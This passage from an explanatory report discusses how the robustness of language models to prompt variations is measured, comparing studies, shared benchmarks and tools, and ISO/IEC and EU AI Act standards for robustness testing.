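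Ashury-Tahan and colleagues gave nine open-weight models 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from IMDB film reviews to GPQA. They tested each example in 24 ways, combining two prompt wordings, either two or four solved examples in the prompt, three levels of random noise and two temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's responses are). They counted a model as robust on an example only if all 24 answers were the same, whether right or wrong.

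Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness across combinations of model and dataset. On IMDB, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer all 24 times for 81% to 94% of the reviews. On ToRR, a separate benchmark of questions about tables, accuracy and robustness were also strongly correlated at the dataset level (0.91).

Some of this link is built into the measure, since a model that answers every version correctly must also be consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared their results with a chance baseline to show that the link goes beyond this. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time, the chance of 24 right answers in a row is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%, well below the observed consistency. But this baseline treats every review as equally hard. A model that always judged 97 of 100 reviews correctly and always misjudged the other three would also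 be 97% accurate, but perfectly consistent. Beating the baseline is therefore weak evidence that mastery brings robustness.

The 92.4% also comes largely from comparing easy tasks with hard ones, because average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA. Models that are about equally accurate on the same task sometimes differ in robustness, which matters to someone choosing between them. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. DrQA and QANet showed a smaller difference of this kind in 2018.

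A model can also be consistent because it is nearly always wrong. On FinQA, the financial questions in ToRR, the 8B version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.04 for accuracy but 0.63 for robustness, the highest of the 14 models. ToRR measures robustness by how much a model's score on each question varies, so a model that fails every version of a question counts as perfectly stable on it.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also did not test closed models, deliberate attacks or edits that change the right answer. BERT handled negation worse than RoBERTa in the CheckList tests, but the size of that gap was not apparent from the models' accuracy on ordinary film reviews.

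To decide between the two views, researchers could take several models with nearly the same accuracy on one task and edit only questions that each model had answered correctly. Some edits would keep the right answer and others would change it. If the models' failure rates differed no more than expected by chance, a separate robustness test would add little. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues could start with their existing data by subtracting each dataset's average from the accuracy and robustness scores and checking how well one score still predicts the other.

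For now, accuracy seems a good rough guide to which tasks a model can handle in varied wordings. It is a poor substitute for a robustness test when choosing between two accurate models, and the February study gives no evidence that accuracy can predict overstability.

### What researchers share

Shared tools exist. Anyone can use TextAttack and CheckList, and Yuan and colleagues also recommend TextFlint, which systematically adds errors to texts. Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench on an evaluation program that many groups already used, and published their code.

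Shared benchmarks exist too, although researchers disagree about which to use. AdvGLUE, for example, contains altered versions of standard language tasks, so different groups can run their models on the same texts. But a fixed set of altered texts may be too easy for a new model, or may have appeared in its training data.

A shared procedure would also specify how to choose the edits, which questions to count and what to report. Three studies made these choices differently, as the following table shows.

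| Choice | 2018 swap test | Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Romanou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The word LIME scores highest | Prompt wording, examples, noise and temperature | Spelling, padding, context and wording |
| Questions counted | Only those first answered correctly | All | All |
| Main result | Share of answers kept | Share of examples with 24 identical answers | Loss of accuracy and brittleness score |

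SCORE, a 2025 framework that Kumar and Mishra describe, comes close to a complete procedure for language models. Testers run ten versions of each prompt, repeat one prompt with five random seeds and shuffle the order of the possible answers. They report the lowest and highest accuracy and the consistency rate. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite SCORE but chose their own 24 versions and a stricter measure of agreement.

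### International standards and European law

ISO and IEC publish a series of international technical standards on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. The first part (ISO, 2021) gives an overview of existing methods. The second (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which include mathematical proofs, and mentions language processing as one use of neural networks. The third covers statistical methods, and ISO lists it as a final draft awaiting formal approval.

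An earlier draft of the third part (ISO, 2025) requires developers to describe the changes a system should withstand, and to set and justify thresholds for acceptable results. They must test each kind of change separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. Under the draft, a system may need to keep its output after some changes and alter it after others. A swap test could meet these requirements if a developer justified the choice of words and set a limit on the failure rate beforehand.

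The draft's table of contents lists general approaches, such as measuring losses of performance, but doesn't list explainers or any test specific to text. The draft also separates assessing robustness from trying to understand a system's performance, although a test guided by an explainer can do both. For example, comparing a news classifier's accuracy on articles with and without "(AFP)" to learn how the name affects it would be an analysis of performance, while checking whether the classifier withstands the removal of "(AFP)" would be a robustness test.

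Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It does not prescribe a test for text models or mention explainers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls the requirements vague and looks to technical standards to clarify them. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

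The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that it has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards on subjects including robustness. Companies that follow such a standard can be presumed to comply with the AI Act. The draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was open for comment until 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), the Serbian version. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the first standard the two organisations approved for the Act covers quality management rather than robustness.
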